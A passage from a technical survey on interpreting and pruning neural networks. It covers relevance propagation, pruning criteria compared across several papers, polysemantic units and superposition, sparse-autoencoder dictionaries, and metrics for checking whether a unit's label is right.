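R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

z_ij = a_i × w_ij        z_j = sum over i of z_ij
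```

Here a is an activation, w is a weight and R is relevance. The shares add up to 1, which gives the conservation rule:

```
sum over i of R(i←j) = R_j
```

Every layer has the same total relevance. Researchers calculate a filter's relevance by adding up the relevance at all positions in its feature map.

If the "dog" output in the example has a relevance of 1, the basic rule gives the fur unit 2/2 = 1, the ear unit 1/2 and the feather unit −1/2. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the feather unit contributed −2.9 instead of −1, the score would be 0.1 and the three relevances would be 20, 10 and −29. One variant, LRP-ε, reduces this problem by adding a small constant to the denominator. Another, LRP-α1β0, leaves out the negative contributions:

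```
R_i = sum over j of [ (a_i w_ij)⁺ / sum over i' of (a_i' w_i'j)⁺ ] × R_j
```

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The weights of the positive and negative contributions, α and β, are 1 and 0 here.

| Unit | Activation × weight | Effect of ablation on the score | Basic LRP | LRP-α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ears | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Feathers | −1 | +1 | −1/2 | 0 |

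The feather unit has a relevance of zero under LRP-α1β0, yet ablating it raises the score from 2 to 3. A unit that suppresses a signal can therefore have zero relevance and still affect the output. If pruning removed the feather unit, the network might start to mistake birds for dogs. The unit would probably receive relevance from the "bird" output, but only if the images used to calculate relevance include birds.

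Relevance also depends on how a network is built. Two networks that give identical outputs can have different relevance scores, for example if one rescales activations in separate layers and the other has the rescaling built into its filters. A comparison between a dense and a pruned network should therefore use the same layout and the same LRP rule for both.

### Where a unit is used, and for which class

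An ordinary LRP heatmap mixes the contributions of all units. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) separates them with concept relevance propagation (CRP). The backward pass starts from one class as usual, but at the chosen layer CRP sets the relevance of every unit except one to zero, so only relevance that flows through that unit reaches the image.

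Suppose unit A has a relevance of 0.7 for "dog" and unit B has 0.3. The pixels around the dog's ear supply half of A's relevance and all of B's. In the ordinary heatmap the ear gets 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. In the CRP heatmap for unit A it gets 0.35, and the other pixels share the remaining 0.35.

Achtibat and colleagues also rank probe images by a unit's relevance instead of its activation. One example is a group of filters in a layer of VGG-16 that had come up in the analysis of a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The images that most activated these filters suggested that the filters respond to white strokes. The images in which the filters were most relevant showed white strokes in written characters.

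One of them, filter 361, also helped the network recognise other classes whose photographs often carried watermarks, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". For "puma" it picked up the animal's whiskers, and for "spider web" the web itself. Achtibat and colleagues warn that pruning the filter to stop the network from relying on watermarks could harm classes that use the filter legitimately. They also set the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and found that these filters supported the answer "safe" but were not decisive for it.

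Another group of filters in a VGG-16 network responded to buttons and keys. On images of remote controls and laptops their activations were partly alike, but their relevance differed:

| Filter | What it responds to | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly negative |

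Filter 446 was active on both kinds of image but mattered mainly for a third class, "typewriter keyboard". Similar activations in two filters are therefore weak evidence that one of them is redundant. LRP-α1β0 would have missed part of this pattern because it produces no negative relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people can draw the right conclusions from these explanations. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants to judge from explanations whether the border had affected the prediction. Each explanation method was tested with 25 people. With CRP, participants were right in 89% of the cases where the border had affected the prediction and 73% of the cases where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, they were right in 75% and 53%, while guessing would give 50% for each.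 Participants nevertheless rated the CRP explanations as the least clear.

CRP can also be used on data other than images. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that takes genetic sequences as input, to find which bases contribute, through a given unit, to the prediction of a given cell type.

### Pruning by relevance

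*Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) uses LRP as a pruning criterion. The method calculates the relevance of every filter on a set of reference images with LRP-α1β0, removes the filters with the lowest relevance, and repeats. Each reference image starts with a relevance of 1 for its correct class, whatever the network's score, so images on which the network is confident do not count more.

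Yeom and colleagues first compared criteria on small networks that sort points on a plane into two or four classes. Each network had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and pruning removed 1,000 of the 3,000 in one step, without fine-tuning. They repeated every setting 50 times and varied the number of reference points from 1 to 200 per class. The table shows accuracy on the training data in per cent, with five reference points per class. The last column shows the share of neurons that the first 250 chosen by LRP and the first 250 chosen by weight size have in common, with ten reference points per class.

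| Dataset | Before pruning | Weight size | Taylor | LRP | Shared by LRP and weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 99.9 | 99.6 | 84.7 | 99.9 | 0.002 |
| Two circles | 100.0 | 97.1 | 87.2 | 99.9 | 0.033 |
| Four classes | 95.0 | 91.0 | 77.3 | 91.9 | 0.098 |

LRP and weight size both preserved the boundary between the classes well, but they chose almost entirely different neurons. Their overlap was 0.002, so the two lists of 250 neurons shared less than one neuron on average. Two random lists would share about 21, an overlap of 0.083. Which units are removed therefore depends on the criterion, and another criterion might have kept most of them with similar accuracy.

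These lists cover only the first quarter of the neurons that pruning removed, and the overlap can grow as more neurons are included. On the half-moons, LRP and the Taylor score shared 0.6% of their first 250 neurons but 64% of their first 1,000. When a network has many dispensable neurons, two criteria can differ widely on which to remove first.

Pruning results can also depend on the number and choice of reference points. With only one point per class, LRP pruning left an accuracy of 85.0% on the half-moons, well below the result of pruning by weight size, which needs no reference points. With ten points per class, Yeom and colleagues compared the 250 neurons that each criterion ranked highest for different random samples of points. The lists from different samples overlapped by at least 93% for LRP, but by only about half for the Taylor score. A researcher studying the units kept by Taylor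 pruning could therefore get quite a different set by drawing new reference images.

Yeom and colleagues adapted ImageNet-trained image classifiers to smaller datasets. They removed 5% of the filters at a time and fine-tuned after each round. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Before pruning | Weight size | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
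| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| VGG-16, Event 8 | 55% | 96.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| VGG-16, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 99.4 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| VGG-16, Oxford Flower 102 | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 94.2 |
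| ResNet-50, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.4 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 98.0 |

LRP always did best, though often by a small margin on VGG-16. The gaps were much larger without fine-tuning. When Yeom and colleagues restricted the networks to three random ImageNet classes and used ten images per class to choose the filters, LRP beat weight size by up to 27 percentage points on VGG-16, 48 on ResNet-18 and 30 on ResNet-50. Accuracy measured right after pruning is therefore a better test of a criterion than accuracy measured after fine-tuning.

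The criteria also removed filters from different depths. In VGG-16, pruning by LRP or weight size removed filters mainly from the later layers, which hold more task-specific features, while pruning by the Taylor score removed more from the early layers, where filters tend to detect edges and blobs. The units removed from the same network could therefore be mostly edge detectors or mostly object detectors, depending on the criterion.

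### When criteria disagree

*Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) found that criteria based on the overall size of a filter's weights rank the filters of a layer in almost the same order. On ResNet-56, pruning with these criteria also gave very similar accuracy after fine-tuning.

Criteria that measure different properties are more likely to disagree. *Filter Pruning by Switching to Neighboring CNNs with Good Attributes* (2019) compared a criterion that selects filters with small weights to one that selects filters similar to the rest. Each chose six of the 64 channels in an early layer of ResNet-18 to prune, and they agreed on four. The two channels that only the first criterion chose had weak activations, while the two that only the second chose showed the rough shape of a cat, as did several other channels. Pruning would thus appear to remove weak units under the first criterion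 and duplicates under the second.

Accuracy often differs too little between pruning criteria to show which is better. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) cut the computation of ResNet-32 by 53%. The pruned network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.35% with two criteria based on weight size, 92.59% with two based on similarity, and 92.64% with all four.

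### Newer ways of using explanations to prune

Yeom and colleagues' approach has a weakness when some classes lose more accuracy from pruning than others. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, argue that a class that loses accuracy also passes less relevance back through the network. The filters that class depends on then rank lower and are likely to be pruned next, which lowers its accuracy further. Setting each image's starting relevance to 1 should weaken this effect, at least at the output.

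Yasui and colleagues' method, DPX-SD, checks the harmonic mean of the class accuracies after each step. This mean falls as the accuracies become less equal. For example, it is 0.90 for two classes at 0.90 each, but 0.89 for classes at 1.00 and 0.80. If it drops, the method halves the number of filters to remove. Once that number reaches one, the method tries up to ten of the least relevant filters and removes the one that does the least harm. On VGG-16, this improved the area under the accuracy curve by about 15% over earlier LRP pruning. Yasui and colleagues also note that, once the class accuracies are out of balance, some fairly relevant filters can be removed with little harm.

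*C-SWAP* (Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, 2025) returns to ablation. It cuts a unit's outgoing connections and measures the relative change in the probability of the correct class. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, counts as −0.25. For each class, it then uses a statistical test on 128 images to check whether the change is larger than chance would explain. A unit is "neutral" if no class shows a significant change. Otherwise, it is "critical" if removing it lowers the probability on average and "detrimental" if removing it raises the probability.

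The test for each class uses a 5% significance threshold. With ten classes and independent tests, a unit with no real effect would pass at least one test about 40% of the time, so a unit labeled "critical" may not matter to any class. Bauvin and colleagues accept these false alarms to avoid removing units that matter to only one class.

*C-SWAP* works from the last layer to the first and deletes each neutral or detrimental unit before testing the next. Bauvin and colleagues compared it with other criteria without any fine-tuning, using the area under the curve of accuracy against pruning rate:

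| Criterion | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| *C-SWAP* | 72.1 | 80.3 |
| Same ablation score, ranked only once | 49.5 | 42.3 |
| LRP | 65.6 | 18.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 |
| Weight size | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 |

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a neutral baseline and the real image. It did well on ResNet-18, as did LRP, but both fell below random pruning on ResNet-50. The second row shows that much of *C-SWAP*'s lead comes from measuring again after each removal, which matters because a unit's contribution depends on which other units remain. When units were ranked only once, at the start, its ablation score did worse than LRP on ResNet-18.

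Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, ranked entire layers by gradient times activation and switched off the lowest-ranked 5%. This score selected different layers than weight size did, which they present as an advantage. But on four of the five object detectors in their main comparison, their score gave lower accuracy than weight size, by 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences are small, and they don't support the idea that the attribution score found the less important layers.

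Concept-based pruning starts from what the network should recognise. Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, train a decision tree for each concept to predict from neuron activations whether the concept is present in an image. Each path through the tree is a rule. One of their example rules predicts a horse if neuron 12's activation is at most 1.65 and neuron 543's is at most 3.21. The method selects the rules that were always correct on the images used to build the tree, keeps every neuron that appears in them, and removes the other neurons.

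Formica and colleagues tested this on the fully connected layers of VGG-19, with ten classes such as "bird" and "truck" as the concepts. They report that the pruned networks were much smaller and had acceptable accuracy. But the rules are a form of decoding, so they don't show which neurons the network used. A tree may also leave out a neuron because another one carries the same information.

### Is a good pruning score evidence of a good explanation?

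A common way to test a heatmap is to delete the pixels it marks as important and check whether the network's output changes. Pruning applies a similar test to units. If a method gives a unit almost no relevance, removing that unit should do little harm. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* and then show where it fails.

Researchers searched for the combination of LRP rules that worked best for pruning and compared it with a combination known for faithful heatmaps. The networks had to tell only three ImageNet classes apart, with ten reference images per class and no fine-tuning. They included convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, whose attention heads combine information from different parts of the image. The scores are accuracy averaged over pruning rates from 0 to 95%.

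| Parts pruned | Tuned for pruning | Known for faithful heatmaps | Yeom and colleagues' rule | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B-16, linear layers | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

In the convolutional networks, the rules that gave faithful heatmaps were also good for pruning. In the transformer, they were clearly worse than the tuned rules, and for attention heads they barely beat random pruning. LRP-ε gives noisy heatmaps, yet it matched the tuned rules on attention heads with a score of 0.85. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that relevance is less noisy in the middle of the network than at the pixels, and that summing it over a whole unit removes more of the noise.

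Their LRP result for ResNet-50 seems to contradict that of Bauvin and colleagues, who found LRP worse than random on the same architecture. But the two groups used different classes and measured pruning differently. Bauvin and colleagues also physically deleted channels. A ResNet's shortcut connections add the outputs of different layers together, so deleting one channel means also deleting the matching channels in other layers, whatever their relevance. The way units are removed can therefore cause a poor pruning result even if the relevance scores are right.

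Hatefi and colleagues' search is also relevant to units that suppress a class, such as the feather unit. They got the best results by calculating both positive and negative relevance and first removing the units whose relevance was closest to zero. LRP-α1β0 cannot be used this way because it does not distinguish a unit that lowers a class's score from one that has no effect.

Which filters are irrelevant also depends on the task. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 could lose only a few per cent of their parameters before accuracy dropped noticeably, so many of the filters removed in the three-class tests must have been useful for other classes.

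Even a very good pruning score shows only that the lowest-ranked units were dispensable for the task, not that the highest-ranked units do what their heatmaps or labels suggest. Hatefi and colleagues also examined heatmaps, in a transformer pruned to recognise corgis. With their tuned rules, the features of a cat sitting next to the corgi faded from the heatmap before the corgi's features did. But the similarity between the heatmaps from before and after pruning had a correlation of 0.99 with the network's confidence, so the heatmaps added little information beyond the confidence.

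## Why does a single unit often have no single meaning?

Labels such as "wheel" and relevance scores both describe single units, which makes sense only if single units are meaningful parts of a network. A layer with 256 units can also be seen as a space with 256 axes. The layer's activations at each position in an image form a point in this space, and each unit's activation is the point's coordinate on one axis. A concept may lie along one axis or along a direction that combines several.

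### Rotating the axes

An earlier study had found random combinations of units just as easy to interpret as single units. Bau and colleagues tested whether this was generally true by rotating the axes of the representation, so that each new axis was a combination of units. If it were true, the rotated axes should be as easy to interpret as the original ones.

Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to grass. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

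```
first  = 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × grass
second = 0.71 × grass − 0.71 × dog
```

A dog alone now produces (0.71, −0.71), and grass alone produces (0.71, 0.71). The first new axis responds equally to both, but the two axes together still distinguish dogs from grass. A later layer could recover the original values by rotating back.

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise scenes. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 mixtures of all the units. Network Dissection matched 80% fewer different concepts to the mixtures than to the original units. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

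The rotation did not make the activations less useful. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. Good accuracy, before or after pruning, therefore doesn't guarantee that single units represent concepts.

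Training choices can also affect whether a unit matches a concept. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, AlexNet's accuracy hardly changed, but far fewer of its units matched a concept. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. However, ResNet-152 also uses batch normalization, and it matched more concepts than the other architectures they compared.

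The rotation experiment is a good argument for studying single units, but it compares them only with random directions. A unit could match a concept better than a random direction does and still respond to several other things. Network Dissection would not show this because it keeps only each unit's highest-scoring label.

### Units with several meanings

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection by joining its labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their search builds formulas step by step, as INVERT's does, but ranks them by IoU. One unit in a scene classifier had the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-label formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

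Across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of this ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was almost certain, because the search adopts a longer formula only if it fits better. The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method that always finds it.

Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and sorted them by hand:

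| What the formula describes | Units |
|---|---|
| Related things, such as kinds of tower | 50 |
| One visual pattern in things with unrelated names | 28 |
| A narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue | 10 |
| At least some unrelated concepts (polysemantic) | 40 |

By this count, 31% of the units were polysemantic, but the exact share depends on what the person reading each formula notices. A reader could take "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for three unrelated things, but all three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar unit, whose top images show toy windmills and dogs. CLIP sorts these images into two groups, but the unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears.

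Logical formulas treat a unit as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe its whole range of activation with a weighted sum of concepts:

```
activation ≈ w1 × p(concept 1) + w2 × p(concept 2) + ...
```

Here p is the probability that the image contains the concept, taken from labels or from an image-text model. The method fits the weights to the unit's activations on thousands of images and keeps at most ten concepts. For example, with the explanation "3 × snow + 1 × dog", the predicted activation is 3 for snow, 1 for a dog and 4 for a dog in snow.

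One unit in ResNet-50 activates most strongly for snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but many of its weaker activations come from dogs and similar animals. A list of its top images would show only the snow equipment, so anyone who relied on that list would not expect pruning the unit to affect how the network recognizes dogs.

These weaker activations matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng ablated each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for 31%.

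Weighted sums of up to ten concepts predicted the activations of units in ResNet-50's last layer with a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's single labels and 0.12 for Network Dissection's. (The tests of LINE gave much lower correlations because they scored the match between label and image differently.) But when Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones, the result scored only 0.07, on a scale where 0 means always predicting the average and 1 is perfect. The weighted sums therefore left most of the units' effect unexplained.

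A simpler improvement is to give a unit several labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that LINE did better when they used several entries from its scoreboard instead of only the top one.

### More features than units

Polysemantic units may arise because a layer represents more features than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can do this by giving the features overlapping directions, so each unit takes part in several features and each feature involves several units.

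The smallest useful example has three features and two units. Each feature produces a fixed pair of activations:

```
feature one   = ( 1,    0)
feature two   = (−1/2,  √3/2) ≈ (−0.5,  0.87)
feature three = (−1/2, −√3/2) ≈ (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. Some activations are negative because they are taken before ReLU. You can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only feature two is present, the totals for the three features are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the readings are 0, 1 and 0. Two units are therefore enough to recover any of the three features when it occurs alone.

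Features that occur together interfere with each other. Features one and two add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives a reading of only 0.5 for each. All three add up to (0, 0), the same as for an image with none of them. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

Labelling the two units by their top images would be misleading. Feature one activates the first unit most, and feature two activates the second unit most. But feature three produces only negative activations, so it would not appear among the top images of either unit.

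Now suppose that structured pruning removes one of the units:

| Feature present | Both units | Second unit removed | First unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Two | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Three | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the second unit leaves feature one intact but makes features two and three indistinguishable, though the remaining unit still signals that one of them is present. Removing the first unit erases feature one but leaves the other two distinguishable. In both cases, pruning one unit affects several features to different degrees. Labeling the second unit the "feature two" unit would leave out that its removal damages feature three just as much.

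### Splitting a unit by its pathways

If a unit has several meanings, different inputs may be responsible for each. PURE uses this idea to split one unit into several "virtual" units:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, calculate how much every unit in the layer below contributes to the activation. The contribution is the lower unit's activation multiplied by the gradient, as in the Taylor score, but here the gradient is that of the unit's activation instead of the loss.
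3. Group images with similar lists of contributions, using a standard clustering method called k-means. Each group becomes one virtual unit.
4. Assign any new image to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

Suppose three lower units contribute 5, 1 and 0 to a unit's activation when the image shows an orca, and 0, 1 and 4 when it shows printed letters. The unit's total activation is similar in both cases (6 and 5), but it comes mostly from different lower units. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit with these two meanings in ResNet-50. Another responded to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Judging by CLIP's similarity scores, a few hundred of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer were activated most by images that fell into two clearly different groups.

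PURE separated meanings better than clustering images by the activations of the whole layer, which also reflect everything else in the picture. But someone has to choose the number of groups, and using two groups did not properly separate the meanings of units that seemed to have three. PURE also uses only the images that activate a unit most strongly, so it would probably miss the snow unit's response to dogs.

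If unstructured pruning cut only the connections that respond to printed letters, the unit would lose that meaning and still respond to orcas.

A unit's outgoing paths can differ too. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studies a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. Its last convolutional units feed into several attention heads, so each unit has a separate path to the output through each head.

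Bu and Gandelsman tested how simple these contributions are by replacing each with its average plus a varying amount of a single direction. When they did this for every pair of unit and head, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. When they did it for whole units, accuracy fell to 66.9%, and using four directions per unit raised it only to 70.0%. One unit responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was strongest for clothing with butterflies on it.

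Most of these paths mattered little. Keeping a fixed fifth of the pairs and replacing the rest with their average contributions lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Pruning whole units would be cruder, because it removes a unit's important and unimportant paths together. Even so, some pairs remained polysemantic.

### Finding concepts as directions

Other methods look for meaningful directions without assuming that they match units. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, do this for one class at a time:

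1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut them into smaller crops, run the crops through the network and average each feature map. The result is a table A with one row per crop and one column per unit.
3. Approximate A as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. This is called non-negative matrix factorization:

```
A ≈ U Wᵀ
```

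4. Read each column of W as the direction of one concept, and the matching column of U as the amount of that concept in each crop. The crops with the largest amounts show what the concept looks like.
5. If a concept is still unclear, take the 10% of crops that contain most of it and repeat the process in an earlier layer.

For example, one concept might have the direction (2, 1, 0) across three units and another (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations of 4, 3 and 3 then contains 2 parts of the first concept and 1 part of the second. The middle unit is polysemantic because it is active for both concepts, though each direction represents only one.

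For the class "chain saw", the concepts included the engine, the blade, tree trunks and people's jeans. In another case, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two concepts that most influenced this classification were dirt and ski pants, probably because many photographs of shovels show people clearing snow. Fel and colleagues estimate influence by varying the amounts of the concepts and measuring how much of the variation in the output each one causes.

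*CRAFT* looks for far fewer concepts than there are units, so one factorization cannot reveal a layer that holds more features than units. Sparse autoencoders, which produced the "spider web" feature in the tests of CSP, can list many more. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the standard form:

```
h = σ(W_E x + b_E)                   encoding
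x̂ = W_D h + b_D                      decoding
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum of |h|
```

Here x is the layer's activations, h is a longer list of feature activations, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction x̂. The second term penalizes using many features, and λ sets the weight of this term. The columns of W_D are the feature directions, which together form a dictionary.

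In the example with two units, an ideal autoencoder would have the three feature directions as the rows of W_E and the columns of W_D. It would encode the activations (−0.5, 0.87) as h = (0, 1, 0) and decode h back to the original pair. The vector h would have one number for each feature, although the layer has only two units.

In practice, a single dictionary direction can combine more than one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. If every wheel in the probe images belongs to a car, "wheel" and "car" may share a direction.

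The results can also depend on the training method. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested sparse coding, a related way of building a dictionary, on a CLIP vision transformer. The basic version produced a dictionary full of duplicate directions. Adding a penalty on similar directions removed nearly all the duplicates, but the directions found then varied more between training runs.

### When is a direction removed?

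Structured pruning removes axes, whereas a concept's direction may involve many of them. If a direction has length 1 and weights d₁, d₂ and so on, the length left after removing a set of units is

```
√(1 − sum of the squared weights on the removed units)
```

Pruning either keeps or removes all of a concept that lies along one unit's axis, but it gradually weakens a concept spread equally over 100 units. As a vector of length 1, the spread-out concept has a weight of 0.1 on each unit. Removing one of these units leaves a length of 0.995, and removing half of them leaves 0.71.

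To tell whether a concept is still readable after pruning, researchers need to check both how much of its length remains and how far its direction is from the others. In the example with three features, when the second unit is removed, features two and three each keep half their length but now point in the same direction.

Unstructured pruning can change the direction that represents a feature without removing any units. For example, if it cuts the connection through which feature two lowers the first unit's activation, feature two produces activations of (0, 0.87) instead of (−0.5, 0.87).

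### Using a dense network's dictionary after pruning

A dictionary trained on the dense network can track these changes if it still fits the pruned network's activations. After unstructured pruning, it can run on them directly. For the turned direction (0, 0.87), the three-feature dictionary assigns 0.75 to feature two and zero to the others, so it identifies the right feature but underestimates its strength.

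After structured pruning, the list of activations is too short for the dictionary, so researchers have to insert zeros where the removed units were. This can produce false readings. With the second unit removed, feature two produces the activation (−0.5, 0). Applying the old dictionary gives a reading of 0.25 for both feature two and feature three, although feature three is absent. The reconstruction is (−0.25, 0), half the true activation, and an error this large suggests that the dictionary no longer fits.

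Gupte and colleagues tested the transfer on language models. They removed half the weights in the main layers of Gemma-2-2B using Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. They compared a dictionary from the dense model with one trained on the pruned model. The table shows the share of the variation in the pruned model's activations that each dictionary could reconstruct.

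| Activations in layer 12 | Dense model's dictionary | New dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the attention heads | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Output of the fully connected part | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Running total after the layer | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The new dictionary reconstructed all three better, though only very slightly for the running total. But its concepts were not always cleaner. In the fully connected part, Gupte and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature could alter one attribute, such as a city's country, without disturbing others. The old dictionary did better on all six attributes they tried.

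A dictionary can even fit a network that no longer works. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied a dense model's dictionary to Gemma 3 1B after pruning half its weights with Wanda. The share of variation the dictionary left unexplained rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 64 to 34,020. Researchers who reuse a dictionary should therefore report the pruned network's accuracy alongside the reconstruction error.

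The results are harder to interpret when a new dictionary is trained and matched to the old one. At 30% sparsity, Borobia and colleagues matched 67% of the dense model's features to features in the pruned model's dictionary. But when they trained dictionaries on the same model from different random starting values, at most 4% of the features matched. The dense and pruned models' dictionaries used the same random seed, so much of the 67% may come from the shared starting point.

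The same problem could affect their most striking result, from the 30% comparison, where 85% of the least often active features had a match, compared with 35% of the most often active. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys general features and spares specialised ones. But rarely active features also get fewer training updates, so they may stay closer to their starting values. Repeating the comparison with different seeds for the two models would help separate these explanations.

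In vision networks, Fel and colleagues' *CRAFT* can calculate the amounts of known concepts in a new image while keeping the concept directions, W, fixed. The same calculation would work on a pruned network's activations. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) instead extracts new concepts from each pruned network, and describes them as much less distinct by the time pruning reaches 70%. A change in these concepts may come from the network or from the new factorization. Keeping W fixed rules out the factorization as a cause, but it cannot reveal concepts that appear only after pruning.

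## How can one check that a unit's label is right?

A label is a prediction that the unit will respond to images containing the named concept and not to others. Most labelling methods return their best candidate even when it is a poor one, so researchers need to test the prediction separately.

A plausible label can be wrong for several reasons. Top-activating images show only the extreme of a unit's range. For example, the ResNet-50 unit whose top images show snowmobiles and skis also responds weakly to dogs. The vocabulary may lack the right word. The probe images may also contain a confound, something that tends to appear alongside the real concept, like the cats in the cartons. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a unit in a chest X-ray network that might be labeled "lung opacity" when it responds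 to markings specific to one hospital.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) relates most such errors to labels that are too broad or too narrow. For example, "animals" is too broad for a unit that responds only to dogs, and "black cat" is too narrow for one that responds to all cats. A confounded label is usually too broad, because the unit stays inactive on many images that fit the label. A label that gives only one meaning of a polysemantic unit is too narrow.

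### Comparing a label with a unit's activations

Many tests compare two lists of numbers. One list holds the unit's activation for each image. The other records whether each image contains the concept, according to people, a dataset's labels or an image-text model. The simplest tests first turn the activations into yes or no, for example by counting the top 5% as active, and then calculate:

```
recall    = images with both / active images
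precision = images with both / images with the concept
IoU       = images with both / images with either
```

Here "both" means the unit is active and the concept is present. These definitions treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Other researchers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the meanings of "precision" and "recall". Yan and colleagues use the swapped version, so it helps to check the formula before comparing results.

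Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only for the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The last column adds the correlation, which the next formula defines.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
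| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Undefined |

Many studies show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this measures only recall, so for a unit that responds to pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" would both get a perfect score. Precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" for this unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is highest for "pet".

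Correlation needs no threshold, because it uses the full range of activations:

```
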